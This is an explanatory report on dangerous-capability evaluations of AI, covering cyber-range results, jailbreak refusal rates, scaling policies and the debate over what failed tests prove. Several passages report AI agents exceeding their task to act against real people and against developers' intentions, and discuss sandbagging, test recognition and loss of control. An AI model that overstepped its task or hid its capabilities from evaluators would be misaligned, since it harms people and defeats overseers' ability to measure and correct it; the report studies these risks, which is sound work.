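# What dangerous-capability evaluations can and cannot settle about catastrophic AI risk

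## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and how its results are used

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can perform tasks that could contribute to large-scale harm. Most of these tests cover attacks on computer networks, the making of biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of AI systems to work for long periods, or to do AI research, without human help. AI companies run them on new models before release, and government institutes and private firms run their own. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model and which protections to add before they do, and governments use them to help decide what to tell businesses to prepare for. People also cite the results in the wider dispute over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

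### From a feared harm to a required safeguard

Evaluators start from a threat model, which states who or what would cause the harm and by which steps. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a non-expert who builds a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Nobody can test that directly, so CSET identifies outcomes that would have to come first, such as the model being able to supply technically sound protocols for dangerous agents. It then identifies things an evaluator can measure, such as the model's score on biology questions or the time people save in drawing up a plan. A safe, measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one is called a proxy task. All dangerous-capability evaluations rely on proxy tasks, so anyone who uses a result has to assume that skill at the proxy task goes with skill at the dangerous one.

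The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a system to show its best performance through prompting, tools, software around the model or further training. It can change the score a great deal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied the token budget, the cap on how many tokens (fragments of text, often short words) a model may read and write in one attempt. Budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size substantially raised scores on tests of mathematics, cybersecurity and some other skills, though not on every test. Newer models gained the most. A model can therefore score low simply because it ran out of budget.

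For that reason, evaluators treat a score as a lower bound on what a system can do, not an upper bound. A null result, in which the dangerous capability does not appear at all, proves less than a success does. Its weight as evidence depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the tests would have revealed the capability if the system had it.

Developers compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability set before the test at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a known pathogen, it will release that model only with filters that block such requests. Because models can improve between tests and testers can underestimate them, a careful developer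 sets the threshold below the level it thinks dangerous. The gap between the two is the safety buffer.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a system can do, while propensity evaluations test what it tends to do when it has a choice. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, reported an accident in one of its cyber tests. Agents, which are models that run in a loop with software tools, had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI had given them internet access because a human attacker would have it. The test was meant to measure ability but produced evidence about propensity. The institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026),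 could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run. Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes propensity harder to measure because a system that notices may behave differently.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold up when people try to get past them. OpenAI tested its flagship GPT-6 Astra against a set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts that aim to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The model refused 91.5% of these requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures come from OpenAI's own prompts, and new jailbreaks may succeed more often. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has automated the search for jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it met a goal of finding at least as many ways around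 its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Capability tests, by contrast, often run with the safeguards switched off, so the same model can have a high capability score and a high refusal rate.

Which of these tests matters depends on the threat model. Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system as a tool. Loss of control is harm caused by AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguishes the two by remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Preventing misuse depends on the safeguards that developers install and how they test them, while preventing loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back. An attack on a company's network could belong to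 either category. If a criminal orders the attack, the relevant evidence is the system's capability and the strength of its safeguards. If the system starts the attack unasked, refusal rates are of little use, and the relevant evidence is its capability and its propensity to act this way.

Misuse also raises the question of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other means they have. CSET describes uplift studies, in which some testers work with the model and others without it. These studies can show that the model lets less skilled people succeed, or lets people achieve something more dangerous than they otherwise could. A model that answers every question correctly may still give little uplift if the answers are easy to find elsewhere.

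### A test from start to finish: The Last Ones

AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" has most of these parts. The threat model is an attacker who already has a way into a company's network and leaves the rest of the work to an AI agent. The proxy task is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database on a fictional corporate network. McFadyen and colleagues write that the agent has to map the network, exploit weak machines, steal credentials, move from host to host and take programs apart to see how they work. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

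The elicitation was fairly simple. The institute used a standard agent program, gave it Kali Linux (an operating system that comes with hacking tools) and some additional cyber software, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to process, the program replaced the older parts with a summary. The score was the number of steps completed.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens when it reached the 100-million limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber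 evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

With only ten runs, the two counts alone cannot establish that the newer checkpoint was better. An exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65% after 3 successes, and from about 26% to 88% after 6. Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an attack on industrial equipment, give some independent evidence of improvement. The April checkpoint never finished this range, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. However, AISI had warned in April against reading much into the earlier failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and so gave little evidence of what it could do against industrial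 machinery.

The simulation has no active defenders and lacks defensive software that real companies often run. The agent starts with network access and is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once somebody had gained access to the network, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Others carry out the remaining steps, with developers applying thresholds under their own frameworks and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advising organisations on defence.

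AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls and that its builders planted no route to compromise. The agent had to take control of the research section by recovering the scrambled password of its chief administrator account. Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The gap between the models is so wide that the number of runs is no longer the weak point. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks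 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The new range addresses some of the objections to The Last Ones, but not all. Its machines ran automated protection, but no human or AI team responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of Windows' built-in defences. Unlike most companies' networks, the range had no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer machines, so Zero Energy, too, mostly tested what happens after the break-in. AISI did not measure uplift, the help that a human attacker would get from the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports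 Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's request that readers take the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", which this report calls a lower bound.

### Early history

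The programme behind these tests took shape in 2023. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and non-profits argued that developers should test models for both dangerous capabilities and the inclination to use them, and that the results should govern decisions about training, release and security. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models for the capabilities, covering persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a system's ability to spread and sustain itself) and self-reasoning. It found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. At that time, by AISI's account, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level cyber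 tasks 73% of the time.

### Who tests today, and under which rules

Developers do much of the testing themselves, under frameworks they write. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, under which the company publishes periodic risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changed thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The report also shows how the company uses test results. Its case about misaligned models, meaning models with goals their makers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Critics regard the third version of the policy as a retreat. In a list reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,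 Nathan Calvin complains that under the third version Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot offer enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 edition, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. That edition tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 edition added a level for harmful manipulation and expanded its coverage of models that might resist correction or shutdown.

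Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most capable models, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that the Code leaves this word vague. The paper found that outside evaluators can often only send a model queries and read the answers, and that they usually have days for the work when they could use weeks. AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access, the highest of which would let evaluators inspect a model's internal workings and train it further.

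Private firms test as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any in the top tier. The rules may soon tighten. Barkha Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would require government agencies or licensed third parties to test frontier models. The proposal, which has not become law, would also let regulators block the release, internal use or training of models whose risks they judged unacceptable.

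### What the results are supposed to settle

Arguments about AI catastrophe often involve several claims at once. One is that an existing system can, or cannot, carry out a given step of an attack. Another is that criminals or states could use that ability to cause mass harm to people who defend themselves. A third is that a system would take such a step without being asked. Some arguments rest mostly on claims about systems that nobody has built yet. A success on Zero Energy is direct evidence about what two particular models can do, but it bears on the other claims only if further premises hold.

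Any of these claims can be a crux, meaning that settling it would change a person's view on the main dispute. A test can change someone's mind only if it addresses that person's crux and gives a clear answer, and many tests don't do both. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the term "grey zone" for the range in which nobody can show convincingly that a risk is low or that it is high; Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity". People disagree about who must prove what within that range. Which claims about catastrophe could results like AISI's confirm or refute, and have such results brought the people who hold those claims closer to agreement since 2023?

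## Four views of what evaluations can settle

People who argue about dangerous-capability evaluations mostly accept the scores but disagree about what follows from them. Four positions cover most of that disagreement. Supporters of capability thresholds believe that a test can get people with opposite expectations to accept the same policy. Others treat a score as a lower bound on what a model can do and warn against basing policy on it. Critics of the debate about extinction reply that showing an ability in a test does not by itself make a model dangerous in practice. More recently, some evaluators have argued that the evidence is too thin to settle much, and that the remedy is to produce and publish better evidence. A person can consistently hold more than one of these views.

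### Thresholds can produce agreement

In 2023 a few people who feared an AI catastrophe looked for a policy that their critics could also accept. They proposed the responsible scaling policy, a set of if-then commitments under which a developer pauses if it finds a dangerous capability before adequate protections are ready. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a non-profit that designs tests of AI agents and was then called ARC Evals, addressed the idea both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. In *We’re Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) listed the doubters he hoped to win over: people who think the risks are far off or ridiculous, people who think the risks are real but expect protective work to keep up, and people who think the risks are real but perhaps small and care more that the United States stays ahead of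 other countries.

Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something much like it, at between 10% and 90% if people built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the path they were then following. He would have chosen a worldwide pause if everyone had shared his views, but he saw no coalition for one, so he backed conditional promises. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and so had a financial interest in the company.

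The case rests on the fact that people can agree on what to do if something happens while disagreeing about whether it will. Suppose, for illustration, that one person puts the chance that the next model can guide a novice to a working pathogen at 1%, and another puts it at 25%. Both agree that strict safeguards would cost C and, if the model has the ability, prevent a harm of 10C. If the developer adds the safeguards regardless of any test, the expected gain is 0.01 × 10C − C = −0.9C for the sceptic and 0.25 × 10C − C = +1.5C for the worried person, so they disagree about whether to do it. If the developer adds them only when a reliable test finds the ability, the sceptic expects a gain of 0.01 × 9C = 0.09C and the worried person 0.25 × 9C = 2.25C. These gains are very unequal, but both are positive, so both people can accept the rule while still disagreeing about how likely the model is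 to have the ability.

METR's policy director made the same point at a security conference. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) said that people who think dangerous capabilities are far away, or nonsense, have no reason to be upset, because if they are right the policy requires nothing of them. He added that thresholds let people discuss particular threat models instead of trading intuitions about the speed of progress.

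All this assumes a reliable test, a condition METR stated in brackets: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" If the test misses one in ten models that have the ability and raises a false alarm for one in ten that don't, the worried person's expected gain falls only to 1.95C. But the sceptic now expects a loss of about 0.02C, because at the sceptic's 1% estimate more than nine in ten alarms would be false. METR acknowledged that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

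Supporters also assume that signs of dangerous capabilities will appear in time to be detected. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that stronger signs will probably appear before anything catastrophic happens. He guessed that very good policies, properly carried out, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He did not consider the remaining risk acceptable, and he expected a more pessimistic person to see at least a 10% chance of global catastrophe even if every developer adopted such a policy.

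A workable test must also stand in a known relation to the danger. Karnofsky took up this problem in a primer, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example of a threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal evaluation would be an uplift study in which capable people without expertise try to build the weapon itself. Nobody can run that, so Karnofsky works down from it:

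- Participants could attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless pathogen.
- A human expert could play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which would show researchers where novices need help and give them material for automated questions.
- Evaluators could ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, a strictly easier task than the dangerous one. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons.

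Developers would act when such tests suggest that the tripwire is near, which gives them a safety buffer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) turned the scheme into company rules. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that a system would need to survive and copy itself without human help. The policy defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counted an ability as present if extra work costing less than 1% of the training budget could bring it out. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever capabilities outran safeguards, and to define the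 tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model, which left the requirements for far more capable systems to be decided later.

Supporters expected the agreement to grow from there. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was for people to accept that some conditions would justify a pause, since they could revise the conditions later. METR said voluntary promises would not be enough and wanted regulation to follow. Karnofsky later supported Anthropic's decision to drop its promise of a unilateral pause.

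### A score is only a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations should continue, but that developers and governments should not rely on them as the main way of keeping AI systems safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that was warning of extinction from advanced AI long before today's models existed.

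Barnett and Thiergart's argument depends on distinguishing existing systems, which evaluators can run and question, from future systems, whose abilities people must infer. It also depends on distinguishing misuse from harm by misaligned systems that act on their own. They hold that evaluators can assess the misuse of existing systems, but only in principle and with great effort. In their view, more testing of the present kind will never let evaluators forecast future systems reliably or assess autonomous ones robustly.

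On this view, evaluations establish a lower bound on a system's ability. A system that answers 60% of the questions in a set correctly will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But criminals' tasks do not come from that set, and the system may perform better outside the test than in it. Developers therefore know that their protections must cover at least the ability they have seen, but they cannot tell how much further the protections should go.

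A failure proves much less, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a system's full capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material it reads during a task. A system that narrowly fails at every component of an attack might learn the missing skills during the attack.

Misuse is easier to evaluate because the evaluator has an identifiable opponent and needs to know only what people can get out of the system, not its full potential. If evaluators search harder and better than any attacker and still find no way to do harm, then attackers should find none either. This standard is very demanding because evaluators have to think of every route an attacker might take. They also need advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train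 it for the dangerous task. Somebody must then keep those advantages from attackers, so the argument for safety depends on how well the developer guards the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, attackers work on nearly the same footing as the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state, whose abilities are secret. They add that current evaluations very probably fail the standard even for existing systems.

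To assess future systems, evaluators look for precursors, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. A safety buffer is useful only if precursors exist, evaluators can measure them, and enough time passes before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can go wrong. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ability appears between rounds of tests. Or a third factor, such as a better training method or a better way of using existing models, could produce both abilities at once, and evaluators could not foresee this from tests of the current model.

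Autonomous systems are harder still to evaluate because they decide which of their abilities to use. Evaluators could miss an ability that a misaligned system later exploits. Such a system might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some researchers hope to prevent this by training the system on examples of the task until it shows its true level. Barnett and Thiergart answer that nobody can supply examples of attacks that no human has discovered. Evaluators cannot rely on measuring propensities instead. They can set up a honeypot, a staged chance to do harm unobserved, and a system that does harm there is misaligned, but one that does not may be safe or may have recognised the test.

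Together, the two distinctions give four cases:

| | Misuse by people | Harm by a system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing system** | Evaluators can assess it in principle, if they outdo every likely attacker | Evaluators cannot assess it robustly, since the system may use abilities that they missed |
| **Future system** | Nobody can forecast it reliably, but thorough tests of the finished model could still catch it before release | Nobody can forecast it reliably, and tests of the finished model may come too late |

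Barnett and Thiergart worry most about powerful misaligned systems. A developer can test a finished model for misuse risks and decide not to release it, but a powerful misaligned system could do damage during training or while staff use it inside the company, before anyone tests the finished model.

In all four cases, evaluators test only for dangers they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a result can show the latest point at which people must act, but not that waiting until then is safe. They accept that evaluations give governments a shared reference point and can build support for restrictions. Because tests understate abilities, Barnett and Thiergart want developers to set much lower thresholds than accurate tests would require, and to halt on crossing one until they can make a principled case for safety.

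### Capability is not risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that nobody has a validated method for estimating the probability of human extinction, whether the estimate is 1% or 25%. The two Princeton computer scientists first published the essay in 2024. When they reposted it in 2026, they judged the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

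They consider how a forecaster might convince a doubter. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no such group of past cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate a risk from theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, with help from past observations, because the system is purely physical. Nothing comparable exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which may be no more than a guess even when it is expressed as a number.

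Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments limiting freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a state must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that this duty is strongest when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly, as a ban on publishing powerful models would. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

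A dangerous-capability evaluation would not be enough to supply the missing method, for reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who uses it and in what setting. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm lies in the page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. A model that refused to write any such message would have to refuse to write ordinary emails. On this view, a model has no fixed level of safety that a test could discover.

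The risk depends partly on how people can access the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, anyone who has them can undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests, as Karnofsky also noted in the Carnegie Endowment primer. The model could get the same score on a capability test in both situations.

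The danger also depends on defences. The ability to find flaws in software is less useful to an attacker if the owners have already used a similar system to find and repair them. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this, and measured danger against what people could do without the model. A model that was no less capable than before might move from needing level 3 protections to needing only level 2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if the dangerous information became easy to find elsewhere.

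The third factor, deployment, extends the argument from misuse to loss of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People and organisations decide how much power to give a system. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to give it power slowly, after it has proved reliable in less important work. Stories in which a system suddenly pursues a mistaken goal with catastrophic power assume that somebody gave it that power without such a trial.

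This leaves tests with a narrower purpose. An evaluator who finds that a model can help with a kind of attack can warn the people who defend against it and study how much more the model lets attackers do. But most protection against misuse has to come from outside the model, from measures such as email scanners, software patches and controls on laboratory supplies. A test of the model alone leaves these out, so anyone who wants to know whether an ability will cause mass harm must also examine each of them.

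### The evidence is thin, but people can make better evidence

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their training after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions. People in the industry began to discuss what outside evaluators should do, such as verifying that companies were keeping promises to slow down, judging their safety cases or auditing their compliance with their own policies. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She considers these jobs useful but thinks the discussion has got ahead of the science.

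She describes the science on loss of control as nascent, "to put it generously". Evaluators have no settled method for measuring whether an increasingly powerful system would try to undermine human control or seize it. Companies report scores on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the model to do well on those tests. Even forecasts a few months ahead are unreliable. Nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly produce systems able to overpower governments, or all of humanity.

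A claim can be verified only if it is precise enough to turn out false. Cotra finds that companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too general for that, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Another example, not hers, is the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. To check this, an auditor would first have to decide which capabilities count as strong, how hard the company should have looked for them, and how small a chance counts as unlikely. Two competent auditors could decide these differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same facts.

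Cotra thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level will probably take shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders. But she thinks people cannot sensibly discuss standards until they share an understanding of how large the risk is now, what each company is doing about it and how well those efforts work. They do not yet have a shared understanding of any of these. She therefore gives priority to producing far more, and better, concrete evidence, much of which she thinks companies should generate and publish. Outside investigators can add to it by forming hypotheses about the risk and devising a variety of ways to test them, as scientists do. They do not have to wait for companies to make claims or limit themselves to testing those claims.

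Cotra adds a condition, which she calls evidence transparency, that investigators should publish as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could read the report and form their own view on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators' judgement. She expects three benefits.

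Companies would learn from one another. Researchers at AI companies already study their competitors' papers and risk reports, because social and legal obstacles make it very hard to share detailed information privately. Those documents usually lack the detail another company would need to copy a method and test whether it works on its own systems.

Scientists outside the companies could take part in the argument, but at present they know too little about what happens inside to contribute much. A catastrophic loss of control would harm them as much as anyone, though they stand to gain much less than company staff from faster progress. Cotra expects that their participation would change how the industry balances safety and speed.

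Outsiders could also judge the evaluators if investigators had to explain what they saw and how they analysed it. If an investigator spends weeks inside a company and gives only a one-line verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the inquiry was thorough or lenient. A fuller explanation would make weak work easier to spot and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

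Cotra concedes that transparency will always be incomplete, since companies have trade secrets to protect and investigators have limited time. She offers an imperfect example, METR's August 2026 report on the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR published its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Even so, she thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

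### Where the views part

Supporters of the four views could agree on every score in a developer's report and still disagree on these points:

- Whether a failed test justifies going ahead. Threshold policies depend on this, since a model that stays below the line may proceed without new safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart allow it only for misuse, and only when the testers have outdone every likely attacker.
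- Whether tests of today's model give warning about the next one. Christiano thinks they probably will, in time for developers to act. Barnett and Thiergart see no good reason to count on precursors arriving first, or at a useful distance.
- How much real-world harm a passed test implies. A threshold policy treats the ability as sufficient reason to add protections. Narayanan and Kapoor would first ask who has access to the system, what it is connected to and which defences stand in its way.
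- Whether any test can show what a system would choose to do. Barnett and Thiergart think that watching a system's behaviour can expose bad propensities but never establish good ones. Cotra agrees that nobody has a settled method, but expects open-ended investigations to produce informative evidence anyway.
- What a promise is worth once a model reaches the threshold. The hope of 2023 was that sceptics and worriers would accept the result because both had accepted the rule. Later events can show whether they did.
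- Who has to prove what when the tests are inconclusive. Barnett and Thiergart would make the developer halt until it can show that the system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on the government that wants to restrict it.

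## What a failed test shows

Threshold policies let a developer go ahead when a model fails the tests. This makes sense only if the tests would usually have found the ability in a model that had it. Tests can easily miss an ability, as people have shown several times by running the same model under two different set-ups.

### The same model under two set-ups

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. One group of tests asked a model to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of the memory a program has reserved and so change what the program does. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Later that year Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, ran GPT-4 Turbo on the same tests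 inside a program they had built, called Naptime. It scored 0.71 with one attempt at each task and 1.00 with ten. Barnett and Thiergart cite the case to show that evaluations give no upper bound on what a model can do. They describe these figures as the share of flaws the model exploited, but the figures are average scores that include partial credit.

Meta's prompt gave the model a program's full source code and asked for a single string of text, with no written reasoning and no way to try out the answer. Naptime let the model browse the code, use a debugger, run Python scripts and take up to 16 steps per attempt, and it checked each answer automatically. Glazunov and Brand argued that human experts also work by guessing, testing and correcting, so a test that forbids this cannot measure what a model can do.

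Extra attempts without the tools achieved little. Given Meta's prompt 20 times per task, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.20, and all of its solutions were partial. An evaluator who only ran the test 20 times would have seen no complete exploit from a model that could produce one for every task. Wording mattered too. Meta's prompt never said that the program had a flaw to exploit, and adding one sentence saying so raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, over 20 attempts in Naptime, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

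Better scores can also mislead. In a harder group of tests, which require the model to crash a program, the best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76 in Naptime, but some of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55. Glazunov and Brand also shared some of Meta's doubts about practical effects, because the tasks were small and always contained a flaw, and they thought such tools needed substantial progress before the tools would matter to working security researchers. Meta's score therefore badly understated what the model could do, but Meta's forecast about the near future may still have been right.

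A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. It does not test a dangerous capability, but ARC Prize, the non-profit behind it, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that pass information between the model and the test, and published the scores in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

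| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as wide at each setting. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, the model beat its best result on the Standard harness by 34 points. The better runs were also cheaper. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% result cost $26,000.

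OpenAI had already found the likely cause when testing the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. A developer has an interest in finding set-ups that raise its model's score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point to the same cause.

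ARC Prize keeps both scores because they measure different things. The standard score, from a plain harness shared by all models, allows a fair comparison between them, while the adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing one kind of score with the other gives a wrong result. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol sets an adapter score against a standard one, and admits that TNW had printed it too. For a dangerous capability, the relevant set-up is the best one an attacker could use. OpenAI sells access to both set-ups, so the standard score would have been a poor guide to what a criminal could get out of Astra.

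### How much the budget hides

Evaluators can also miss an ability by setting the token budget too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's suite of narrower cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. With smaller budgets, the tests would have recorded failures on all of these tasks, even though the models could do them.

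A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, as AISI found. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. Since the worrying tasks are often long, an evaluator who caps the budget is most likely to miss the capabilities that the threat model covers.

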